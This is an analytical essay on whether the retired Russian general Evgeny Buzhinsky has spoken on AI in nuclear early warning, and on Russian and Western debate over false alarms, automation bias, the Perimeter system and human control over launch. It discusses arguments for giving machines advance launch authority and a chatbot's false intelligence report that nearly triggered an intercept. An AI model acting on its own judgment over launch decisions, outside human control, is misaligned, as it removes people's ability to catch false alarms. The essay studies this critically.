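# Evgeny Buzhinsky on AI in nuclear command and early warning

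## Buzhinsky's career and what he has said about AI and nuclear weapons

Evgeny Petrovich Buzhinsky (also spelled Buzhinskiy), born in 1950, is a retired Russian lieutenant general and arms-control specialist. He joined the Soviet armed forces in 1968, served as an officer of the General Staff from 1976 to 1992, and then moved to the Defence Ministry's department for international treaties. He became its head in 2001 according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, or in 2002 according to the European Leadership Network. In 2009 he retired from the military and joined the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on nonproliferation and arms control, whose executive board he has chaired since 2014. He was also deputy chief executive of the Vega Radio Engineering Corporation until 2018, according to the PIR Center's *Evgeny Buzhinsky* page. In April 2026 he was still chairman at the PIR Center, vice-president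 of the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC, a foreign-policy think tank), head of a centre for political-military research at Moscow State University, and professor at the Higher School of Economics, according to the PIR Center's *Evgeny Buzhinskiy celebrates his 76th birthday* (2026).

No source was found in which Buzhinsky speaks for himself about AI in nuclear weapons systems, or about autonomous weapons, early warning or when to launch. He did sign three joint statements, probably from around 2018, with about forty other former officials and experts. The statements cover nuclear war by error and cyberattacks on nuclear systems, but do not mention AI. They are still relevant because one of the dangers they describe, a false report of a missile attack, is also a central worry about putting AI into warning systems.

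### Warning and launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that leaders use to receive warning of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to the forces. It includes the early-warning system, in which satellites look for the heat of a rocket launch, ground radars detect the missiles later in their flight, and command posts combine their data and report a possible attack to the leadership.

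A leader who receives such a report can wait or fire back at once. Launching on warning means firing back after the system has detected an attack but before the first warheads land, so that the attack can't destroy the missiles first. It is one of three options that Russia and the United States inherited from the Cold War, along with striking first and retaliating after an attack has hit. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) saw no reason to think that either country had given any of them up. Strategic missiles take 15 to 30 minutes to arrive. Detecting them, checking the report and sending an order take up part of that time, so the leader has only minutes to decide.

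The danger of this option is that the leader acts on a warning before any warheads have landed to confirm it. Another Carnegie Endowment (2015) article described launch on warning as the riskiest choice because an error or malfunction could set off a catastrophe. According to the same article, Pentagon officials periodically played down the option's role and said they preferred to retaliate after an attack, because that leaves time to analyse what has happened. However, some of the missiles may be destroyed before they can be launched.

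### The 2015 commission on nuclear alert

The earliest document Buzhinsky may have contributed to is a 2015 report by a commission of Global Zero, an international movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. None of the sources found names him as a member. In its press release, Global Zero described the commission, led by the retired American general James Cartwright, as a group of former generals, admirals, defence ministers and security experts from twelve countries, including Russia. Many retired Russian officers, including Buzhinsky, fit that description.

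Buzhinsky's membership would matter a good deal because the commission took a definite position on launch posture. According to Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger Alert*, the members wanted Russia and the United States to drop launch on warning from their strategy immediately, take 20% of their nuclear forces off launch-ready alert within a year, and take all of them off within ten years. A later agreement would commit every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons off high alert. The commission hoped to reduce dangers including computer error, false warning of an attack and rushed decisions. If Buzhinsky had signed these proposals, he would have rejected launch on warning outright, which goes much further than anything he is known to have signed.

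### The statements he signed

Buzhinsky signed three statements by the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group as "E. Buzhinskiy". This is an informal group of former and serving officials and experts from the United States, Canada, Russia and fifteen European countries. Its conveners were the former British defence secretary Des Browne, the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger, the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov and the former American senator Sam Nunn. RIAC, where Buzhinsky was vice-president, was one of the four organisations behind the work. He signed with that title, his PIR Center post and his military rank.

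The statements are undated, and their order is uncertain. In the one on reducing nuclear risks, the signatories urged governments to build on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead of "contemplating its termination", so it was very likely written before the United States left the deal in May 2018. All three describe the group's convenors as having worked together "for the past three years", which suggests that the statements come from roughly the same period, though organisations do reuse such paragraphs.

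The statement on nuclear risks is the broadest. In it the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group called "a fateful error triggered by an accident, miscalculation, or blunder" the likeliest route to nuclear catastrophe. The signatories thought that tension between NATO and Russia made this worse, as did the lack of communication between military and political leaders and the possibility of deliberate cyber threats. They then made three requests:

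- Leaders of nuclear-armed states in the region should reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.
- Governments should preserve the existing arms-control agreements. These were the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, with full compliance by both sides, and the 2010 New START treaty on strategic weapons, which they wanted extended through 2026.
- All countries should support and comply with the Iran deal.

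The signatories feared an error above all, yet none of their three requests would change how a warning system works, how long a leader has to decide, or whether missiles stand ready to launch. The connection they drew between the requests and the risk of error was political. Treaties make each side's forces more transparent and predictable, and a shared declaration shows that leaders accept responsibility for avoiding war. This approach is familiar from arms-control negotiation, and Buzhinsky had spent seventeen years in treaty work, but a text with so many signatories is weak evidence of his personal priorities.

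A second statement, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Dialogue Among Governments to Address Cyber Threats to Nuclear Facilities*, comes closest to the subject of machine warnings. The signatories argued that cyber threats make human error, accidents and miscalculation more likely. They said an attack by a state or some other group could lead to theft of nuclear material, sabotage of a nuclear facility, a false warning of a missile attack, or an intrusion into nuclear command and control. The worst outcomes they had in mind were a disaster on the scale of Fukushima and the use of a nuclear weapon, including "war by mistake". They asked governments to reach at least informal understandings about these dangers, beginning with clear "rules of the road" for cyber activity around nuclear systems.

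That statement describes a false warning caused by an intruder who breaks into a system and makes it report missiles that do not exist. An AI model that misreads genuine sensor data could give the same officers the same false report, with the same few minutes to judge it, without any attack. The statement shows Buzhinsky endorsing the view that false warnings could lead to nuclear war. But the remedy he endorsed, an understanding between governments about cyber operations, would do little about a warning system that makes an error without outside interference.

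The third statement, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Cooperation among Governments to Address Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons*, widens the list of targets. Its signatories held that every country with nuclear weapons is vulnerable to cyberattack. The possible targets they listed included planning, early-warning, communications and delivery systems, as well as the weapons themselves. They warned of a launch through miscalculation, unauthorised use or a failure of deterrence, and proposed a bilateral dialogue with Russia and more international cooperation.

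His signature is slightly weaker evidence here. The list of names below the text has the heading of a different statement, on crisis management and strategic stability, so someone may have attached the wrong list. The phrase about dialogue "with Russia" is also plainly written from outside Russia and would be odd wording for a Russian general to propose, though he may have been happy with the substance. The other names include a former head of British intelligence and three American officers who had served as NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and a text they could all accept was bound to be general. The signatures show the minimum that Buzhinsky was willing to support in public, but they don't show what he would have added or disputed.

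The group later took up "fail-safe" reviews, in which a nuclear-armed state examines its own systems for ways they could fail. Buzhinsky's name is not on the group's February 2023 or February 2026 statements about these reviews.

Four themes recur in the debate about AI in these systems: false alarms, the short time for a decision, automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly) and human control over launch. In the sources found, Buzhinsky addresses only false alarms, and only through the joint statements.

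### Where more of his views might be

He may still have spoken about AI or launch on warning. He published in the PIR Center's journals between 2013 and 2016. In October 2022 he took part in a seminar in Moscow called "Strategic Instability: The Challenge of Reducing Nuclear Risks", and in June 2023 he gave a lecture on the decline of arms control and the risk of a new arms race. These are all close to the subject. He also appears on television. In the PIR Center's *Evgeny Buzhinskiy celebrates his 75th birthday* (2025), the retired general Viktor Yesin credited Russian political talk shows with making Buzhinsky popular as a military expert. He could easily have mentioned warning systems on one of those programmes without anyone writing it down, or in an interview or a RIAC publication.

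Buzhinsky chairs the PIR Center's executive board, but his colleagues' work there does not establish his own views on AI. Vadim Kozyulin, then the center's project director for new technologies, recounted in its *PIR-25* that it had published studies on AI in missile early warning and the control of nuclear weapons. Kozyulin was also the main speaker at the center's April 2026 seminar on military AI, and its account of the event does not name Buzhinsky among the speakers (PIR Center, 2026).

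## False alarms, short decision times and trust in machine warnings

The false missile warnings that Buzhinsky and his co-signatories feared are dangerous mainly because people may not have time to check them. A sensor or computer could report missiles that don't exist, the short flight time of a real missile would limit how long anyone could spend checking, and an officer or leader could then accept the report. AI could make each of these steps more or less likely.

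### How long a leader has to decide

Between Russia and the United States, a land-based missile arrives in under thirty minutes, and one fired from a submarine may arrive sooner. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, used the thirty-minute figure to work out how long an American president would have to order a launch before the warheads landed:

1. The United States needs two minutes to launch its land-based missiles after an order, and twelve minutes to launch those on submarines. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for everything that comes before the order.
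2. Crews in the early-warning centres have to identify the attack, work out what kind of attack it is and report it up the chain of command.
3. Senior commanders have to tell the president what the options are and what each would lead to.
4. The president then has at most twelve minutes to decide, according to a 2012 Global Zero report that Brown and Lewis cited.

The 28-minute figure matters more for launching on warning, because an attacker can target missile silos but has trouble finding submarines at sea. Detection, checking and briefing take about 16 of those 28 minutes. If a missile arrived in 15 minutes, the last moment for an order would come after only 13, so crews and commanders would have to shorten their steps to leave the president any time. These are American procedures. A Russian president faces the same flight times, but Russia's procedures may take more or less time.

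### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

In November 1979 a training tape somehow ended up in a working computer of the American nuclear command system, and the computer reported a Soviet missile attack. By most accounts, officers doubted the report because they contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and none had detected any missiles.

An AI might have done worse. Herbert Lin argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that a system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Only someone who could look beyond that data would realise the warning was false. This is convincing if the tape replaces everything the AI receives. But a check only helps if it uses information that the original error hasn't affected, and an AI with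 its own connection to the radars would have such information. It could notice that the radars showed nothing, much as the officers did.

In 1983, the partly automated Soviet early-warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Petrov later explained that Oko had shown only five missiles, far too few for a surprise attack meant to disarm the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the system, which was new. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, he relied more on instinct than on formal protocol, when the doctrine was that an incoming attack probably required immediate retaliation.

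Petrov relied on an idea of how a nuclear war would start, which the satellite data could not have given him. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worried that a country which trusted its warning algorithms completely might reduce the number of watch officers or remove them, leaving nobody to doubt the next false alarm. But one officer's good judgement doesn't prove that people are reliable, since someone else on duty that night might have passed the alarm on.

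A false alarm can also occur when sensors work properly but the object they detect is misidentified. In January 1995, Russia reportedly mistook a research rocket, launched off Norway by American and Norwegian scientists, for a missile. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the suitcase used for nuclear command, according to Brown and Lewis.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. In an invented example, the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack and about 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

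The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

chance that an alarm is real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of an attack that day before any alarm (the "prior"), d is the share of attacks the system detects, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The table applies the formula to four illustrative cases, all with 99% detection.

| Situation | Daily chance of attack | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
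|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, original system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 days | about 1% |
| Peacetime, better system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 days | about 9% |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 days | about 91% |
| Crisis with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 days | about 50% |

Even a big technical improvement, such as cutting false alarms to a tenth, would leave more than nine in ten peacetime alarms false. A crisis that raises the prior probability of an attack to one in 1,000 has a far larger effect, making an alarm from the original system about 91% likely to be real. The result therefore depends mostly on the prior, which no sensor can measure because it is a judgement about what the other side intends. A leader who puts the chance of an attack at one in 1,000, when it is really one in a million, will treat an alarm as 91% likely to be real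 when the correct figure is 1%.

As the last row shows, forces move around, hold exercises and test missiles during a crisis, which could produce more false alarms just when leaders are readier to believe them. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) described the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. Even if a system has performed well for years in peacetime, its false alarm rate in a crisis may be unknown.

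An AI model also has a prior, even if its developers did not choose one deliberately. If half of the simulated scenarios they train it on are attacks, it will treat attacks as common unless they correct for this. It could then report high confidence in an alarm that is almost certainly false.

### Automation bias

The last step in the chain is automation bias, when a person accepts the machine's reading without proper checks, sometimes despite contrary evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguished two kinds of error: failing to act because the machine gave no alert, and acting on a wrong alert. Believing a false missile warning is an error of the second kind.

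People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. Both mistakes have led to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of the American Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' established practice was to leave the automated settings on. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected this identification and shot the aircraft down.

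*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest of the experiments discussed here. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including Russia, China and the United States, though the Russian and Chinese samples covered only people in cities. Participants had to identify an aircraft in a military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

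This suggests that a short introduction to AI could be worse for warning officers than no introduction if it gives them confidence without teaching them how the system fails. But members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey are in a very different position from trained officers judging an attack.

The more recent experiment tested people a little closer to serving officers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to do the same task, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and matched their trust more closely to how good the advice was. That counts against the fear that military training makes officers defer to machines. Kahn and colleagues thought education and experience with AI might explain the difference,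 but they could not prove it.

There are other possible explanations. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and they did the task about two years or more after the public did, during which time many people became familiar with chatbots. Neither experiment recreated the pressure of a missile warning. Horowitz and Kahn noted that earlier research links time pressure to more automation bias, so a calm survey may understate the bias of an officer who has a few minutes to decide.

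More accurate machines could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cited a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. In the invented example above, the original system gives a false alarm about once in 27 years and the better one about once in 270. Most officers would never see the better system make a mistake, so they might trust it completely when it raised an alarm, even though in peacetime the alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real.

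A false intelligence report during the 2026 war with Iran shows how this can happen outside an experiment. The report described a Chinese ship carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to Schuler's summary of their account (2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, which the chatbot misidentified. The analyst then used AI to put the answer into the standard format for an intelligence report, which apparently made it look trustworthy. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

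The check worked because officials had time to make it and could still call off the mission. A president deciding whether to launch on warning might have twelve minutes, and nobody could recall the missiles after launch.

### What AI could improve

There is still a serious case for AI in early warning. Semi-automated systems already track possible launches, and human analysts may struggle with the growing amount of data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, described several ways AI could help. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in the readings that point to a faulty sensor. The Pentagon has also announced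 plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss.

Combining sensors can make alarms much more reliable. In the peacetime example, suppose radars wrongly confirm a false satellite alarm only once in 1,000 times and detect 99% of real attacks. An alarm reported by both would then be about 91% likely to be real, compared with 1% for the satellites alone. If the radars detected nothing, that would be strong evidence of a false alarm. This works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons, and the 1979 tape shows how a single error could imitate warnings from both.

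Horowitz also argued that critics overestimate the carelessness of armed forces, which want their systems to work, test them strictly and don't like giving up control of their most destructive weapons. He warned of a "trust gap", in which officers ignore a good system that could have exposed a false warning. Still, he thought a little excess doubt might be useful protection when the machine reports a missile attack.

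The main technical objection is the lack of data. Horowitz pointed out that developers would have to train attack-detection algorithms on simulations because there are too few real nuclear attacks to learn from. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute made a similar point about nuclear crises. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that it is often hard to tell how an AI model reached its conclusion, which makes its output harder to judge in an emergency.

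This objection applies to some tasks much more than others. Countries regularly test missiles and launch space rockets, so developers have real examples for recognising a launch, and engineers can inspect a sensor to see whether it is faulty. Nobody has comparable examples for deciding whether several launches are the start of a nuclear war. Lin's criteria for less risky uses of AI support this distinction. He favoured uses where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output and can compare it with a known correct answer, and the rest of the system can run without the AI. Checking sensors for faults between alarms meets most of these conditions. Judging an attack in progress meets hardly any, because a mistake could be catastrophic and the correct answer may not be known until the warheads arrive.

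Software that removes false missile tracks will occasionally remove a real one. A military that fears missing a real attack can set the filter to let more doubtful tracks through, which could also cancel some of the benefit. Su and colleagues noted that such fears may push governments to adopt more AI, and faster.

### What happens to the saved minutes

Faster detection could give a leader more time to think. Su and colleagues accepted this possibility, and Horowitz argued that it could ease the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. But AI can't slow down a missile, so any extra minutes have to come out of the roughly 16 spent on detection, checking and briefing. Some of that time can't be cut much, because ground radars can't detect the missiles until they come into view. If commanders save time by skipping checks, the president gets longer to consider a less reliable warning.

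Experience in conventional war suggests that armed forces may use the time to act faster. In the war with Iran, the American targeting system Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Kahn and colleagues described such systems as key to how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. The comparison isn't exact, because an army choosing targets gains from speed, while a president facing a doubtful warning has good reason to wait. But Horowitz feared that the faster pace of conventional war could push countries towards launch on warning, by making them worry that they would lose before they could make a considered decision.

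More time and better information wouldn't guarantee a good decision. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, described an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered using a nuclear weapon to end a war with Iran. Support was 31.6% when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill two million. The participants had clear casualty figures, but a twentyfold difference in deaths barely changed their answers. When they later saw both options side by side, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. So how an AI system presents options could affect a leader's choice even if every fact is correct. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and a president with advisers might decide differently.

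Changing the war plans could give leaders far more time than faster software would. Brown and Lewis proposed that the president tell the military to plan for retaliation over days, using forces that could survive an attack. This would leave time to confirm that an attack had happened, how large it was and who was responsible. Lin noted that a country without vulnerable missile silos would not need to launch on warning. Global Zero's proposal to drop launch on warning would also allow more time. Leaders could then recognize a false alarm, from an AI or any other source, when no warheads landed.

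## Human control over launch decisions in Russian expert discussion

Russian officers and scholars who discuss AI in nuclear forces almost all want people to stay in control. They can mean at least three different things by this:

- A person gives the order to launch.
- A person checks the warning behind that order, using information that doesn't come from the system that raised the alarm.
- A person can halt an automated process after it has started.

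One form of human control over a launch doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a president could personally order a launch because of a false alarm that nobody had time to check. Petrov gave no launch order in 1983, and his role mattered because he doubted the warning. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) drew on confidential discussions among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. She found that all five countries stress human oversight of nuclear decisions, but that it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it.

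### Perimeter

Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, is a Soviet-built system meant to get launch orders to the nuclear forces if an attack has destroyed the leadership. Its workings are secret. Former Soviet officers described it to Western researchers after the Cold War, and in their account it works roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, such as tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
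3. If the sensors find them, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If it can't, the authority to launch passes to a small duty crew in a protected bunker.
5. The crew fires command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

If this is right, people control the order at two points, when leaders switch the system on and when the crew fires the rockets. But the crew would have little chance to check the warning, because they would know only that their instruments had reported explosions and that the General Staff wasn't answering. Two unrelated faults are unlikely to occur at the same moment, but a single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might produce both signs.

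Leaders could presumably switch Perimeter off while they could still reach it. But it is designed for when they can't, and then only the crew could stop the process, by refusing to act. It is not publicly known whether the crew's orders allow them to refuse or to wait.

Other accounts do not mention the crew. The Russian military commentator Alexander Khrolenko, quoted by the 311 Institute, said that Perimeter went on duty in January 1985 and monitors seismic activity, radiation, air pressure, military radio traffic and early-warning data. He claimed that it can then decide on a retaliatory strike by itself. The American weapons expert Theodore Postol also thought it likely that Russia has an automated retaliation system, according to Standard's *The US anti-missile system would not intercept a single Russian nuclear warhead*.

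Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) in Moscow, disagreed. In an article for RIAC, probably from around 2019, he called an autonomous launch through Perimeter "a theoretical possibility" and wrote that a human always remains part of the chain. He suggested viewing the system as an extra channel for commanding the nuclear forces. His version fits the veterans' account better than Khrolenko's does, but outsiders can't check either version.

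Whether early-warning data can trigger Perimeter also matters. If the system responds only to explosions, a false report of incoming missiles can't set it off. It might also reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because a leader who trusted it could wait for proof of an attack without fearing that nobody would be left to retaliate. If warning data can trigger it, much of that advantage disappears.

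Whether Perimeter uses AI depends on how AI is defined. Saltini counted rule-based programs, which follow instructions people wrote in advance, as AI, and noted that nuclear command systems have used AI techniques since the Cold War. Perimeter's reported sequence could run on a few such rules. The Russian missile forces' encyclopaedia, which Stefanovich quoted, also defines military AI broadly enough to cover systems that imitate human perception and reasoning. But nothing in these accounts suggests that Perimeter uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data. Saltini considered the newer methods much riskier because they are less predictable and it is harder to see how they reach a result.

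### Who decides whether a warning is real

The broadest survey of the Russian debate is the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) by Oleg Shakirov, who previously worked at the PIR Center, according to the network's *Oleg Shakirov* page. He found two groups of experts that only occasionally overlap. Authors in military journals concentrate on equipment and procedures, while international-relations scholars approach the same problems through diplomacy. Buzhinsky is a general, but the joint statements he signed belong with the second group because they treat false warnings mainly as a matter for agreements between governments.

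Several of the military views below come from anonymous study notes on Shakirov's report, posted on the website Knowt. Because the notes are second-hand, they are better evidence of each person's general position than of his exact words.

Yury Anoshko, head of the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, took the firmest position on warning data. He accepted the use of AI for calculations and for diagnosing faults in radar stations, but insisted that people make the decisions based on the data, because a software error could have "irreversible consequences". He mentioned the film *Terminator* as a warning.

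Colonel Sergei Suchkov, who headed Russia's missile-warning centre in 2022 according to Army Recognition's *Russia missile attack early warning system to get new-generation radars by 2030* (2022), gave the example of a North Korean missile launch that the system detected in March 2022. The equipment worked automatically, he said, but people made the final judgement. Shakirov's report supports his account, stating that radars and command posts established that they had detected a launch, and personnel decided whether it was valid after analysing the missile's parameters.

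In this case people actually checked a warning, which makes it more informative than a general promise to keep humans involved. But it was an easy case, because Russia was not expecting an attack from North Korea and nobody had to decide within minutes whether to retaliate. The check may not have been independent either. If the staff analysed only figures from the same radars, they could have caught a mistake in interpretation but might have missed a fault in the radars.

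Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argued for giving machines more of the work. He said that people can't process the volume of modern radar imagery effectively, and that neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognise patterns from examples, could do it quickly and reliably. Anoshko could accept this, since the network would process the data and a person would still decide.

Zhuravlev's reason for using a neural network is also a reason to doubt the human check. If there is too much imagery for people to process, the officer on duty can't review it to check whether the network was right. He would need another source whose data the same network had not processed, such as a satellite or a second radar. Without one, he would have little basis for rejecting the warning, even though he has the authority to do so.

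Stefanovich wrote in his RIAC article that AI was already supporting decisions about Russia's strategic nuclear forces. People would still assess the situation, take the decisions and use the weapons, but he feared that officers might come to form their views "solely on the basis of a machine's conclusions". He also worried that a hostile intruder could corrupt the data before it reached them. Buzhinsky and his co-signatories warned of a similar cyberattack, although Stefanovich connected it directly to automated decision support.

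Buzhinsky still wanted AI to have a large role. He thought it could assess an attack's size and source and the attacker's possible intentions, then help commanders move forces out of danger and plan the retaliation. Judging intentions, as Petrov did in 1983, is the most doubtful of these uses because developers have no real examples to train a model on.

Commanders oppose automating the launch itself. Colonel General Sergei Karakayev, the head of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, said the system that delivers combat orders is "automated" rather than "automatic" because it needs human input. He rejected the idea that better AI would replace the crews on duty. The military scholar Igor Fazletdinov held that people should not be excluded from the control of nuclear weapons, however advanced AI becomes. The Don-2N radar near Moscow can track more than 100 complex targets automatically, but its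 operators must press a button before defensive missiles launch.

Pressing a button satisfies the first meaning of human control, but not necessarily the second. Karakayev's distinction has the same limit, because it guarantees that a person takes part, but that person may have no information except the machine's output.

Some of the proposed uses are more mundane, such as supply and maintenance. In 2015 Russian military researchers modelled an automated supply system for mobile missile units. They estimated that it would cut information-processing time by a factor of 2.8 and decision time by a factor of 1.3, and double the chance of getting an order through during nuclear or electronic warfare. In 2018 another team presented a neural network that predicts when missile equipment will wear out, and tested it on air conditioners. These systems don't decide whether to launch, but launch crews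 could come to depend on the communications and equipment that the systems manage. Shakirov recommended that governments study how such supporting systems might affect critical ones.

### Could machines get the authority to launch?

Stefanovich considered a fully automated retaliatory strike technically feasible. He thought that giving machines advance authority to launch "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability (a condition in which nuclear rivals have no incentive to strike first) deteriorated quickly.

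Some of that deterioration has happened. Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Strategic Review 2025* that Russia ended its unilateral moratorium on deploying ground-based intermediate-range missiles in August 2025. They argued that if Russia and the United States both placed such missiles in Europe, the situation could become worse than it was before the 1987 treaty banned them, when short flight times threatened the Soviet leadership with a sudden strike. A leader with less time and a greater fear of being killed first has more reason to want a system like Perimeter. This is the kind of pressure Stefanovich had in mind, though it doesn't show that Russia plans to automate a launch.

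Vadim Kozyulin, formerly of the PIR Center and now at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, also warned about a shortage of time. In the slides for his April 2026 talk, *Military Artificial Intelligence*, he called it a strategic *Zeitnot*, the chess term for running short of time on the clock. The risks he listed for people and machines working together included too little human control, too little time to make the right decision, and misunderstandings because the two reason differently. He also noted that AI models invent facts and explain their conclusions poorly. His subject was military AI in general, so these points apply to nuclear warning only by extension.

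Kozyulin's most specific requirement, that operators must be able to stop a combat task in an emergency, concerns the third meaning of human control. He also concluded that control may be indirect and that each state should choose its form. But he was writing about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. An operator may be able to call back a drone that is circling over a battlefield, but an emergency stop in nuclear command would be useful only before launch, so Kozyulin's rule can't be applied there unchanged.

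### Whether AI makes nuclear war less likely

Russian experts disagree more about how AI affects stability than about who should order a launch. Andrei Kokoshin, a former deputy defence minister, hoped that AI would give leaders a clearer picture of a military and political crisis, even during a cyberattack. Defence Ministry researchers led by Protasov said AI could either produce a "universal" deterrence in which nobody gains by attacking, or give one side an illusion of superiority and make unintended escalation more likely.

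Bogdanov and colleagues also thought that AI could strengthen or undermine stability, and that traditional arms-control methods would not work on AI. An inspector can count missiles in silos but can't easily verify what software a command post uses. They proposed talks between governments on principles and limits for AI in the control of strategic nuclear forces.

Kozyulin was more pessimistic. In 2018 he argued that AI was making the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons less clear, so that countries might use nuclear weapons for battlefield tasks and conventional ones for strategic tasks. By 2026 he thought military AI could also set off an arms race, because it gives countries hope of becoming dominant or invulnerable.

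Vasily Kashin, who directs a centre for European and international studies at the Higher School of Economics, raised a different concern. In *AI and the New Nuclear Age*, a column for the newspaper *Kommersant*, Kashin (2026) argued that armies' dependence on AI and drones makes nuclear weapons more useful. During the Cold War, he wrote, a nuclear artillery shell might destroy one company's strongpoint while doing terrible political and environmental damage. The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion would only have disrupted communications temporarily, because the main military equipment had protection against it. Now that armies fight for control of the electromagnetic spectrum, he considered nuclear weapons the most powerful way to win it.

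Kashin's argument applies even when a person makes the launch decision. Someone with accurate information could think carefully and still choose a high-altitude nuclear explosion because its electromagnetic pulse would disable the enemy's drones. All three forms of human control would be in place, and none would prevent it. His argument is weaker if armies can protect their drones cheaply, or if the pulse would damage the attacker's own electronics just as badly.

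How a country understands deterrence also affects what it will want from AI. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2025) argued that AI's effects depend on the strategic assumptions of the people who use it. If rivals understand deterrence differently, AI-supported decisions could become harder to predict.

Stefanovich reported in his article that Russia's Foreign Ministry bases strategic stability on the assured ability to retaliate. On this view, AI that helps Russian missiles survive an attack or get past American defences is stabilising, because it makes retaliation more certain. An American planner might see the same missiles as preparation for a first strike. Two AI systems trained on these different assumptions could interpret the same movement of forces in opposite ways.

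Leonid Ryabikhin, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy and IMEMO, put more weight on the lack of contact between the two militaries than on differences in doctrine as a source of misunderstanding. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), he argued that distrust makes accidental conflict more likely, since human error, technical faults and even natural events can disrupt warning systems and lead to bad decisions. Regular contact would help with either source of misunderstanding by letting each side ask what the other is doing.

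Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2026) argued that deliberately giving up some human control through automation can make a nuclear threat more credible. An opponent may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war, because doing so could be suicidal. If a machine will launch when certain conditions are met, the leader can no longer back down, so the opponent has more reason to believe the threat. They accepted that this raises the risk of an accident. Their evidence came from survey experiments in Britain, which can show how people judge a threat in a hypothetical crisis but not how a government would respond in a real one.

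Automated retaliation adds credibility only if the opponent knows about the machine and believes that nobody can switch it off, which is hard to prove about secret software. If he does believe it, he may attack the system first or automate his own forces. The added credibility also comes from removing the person who could recognise a false alarm. Perimeter, as the veterans described it, is a compromise because it makes retaliation more certain after the leadership is dead but leaves a crew to fire the rockets.

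### Russia's official position

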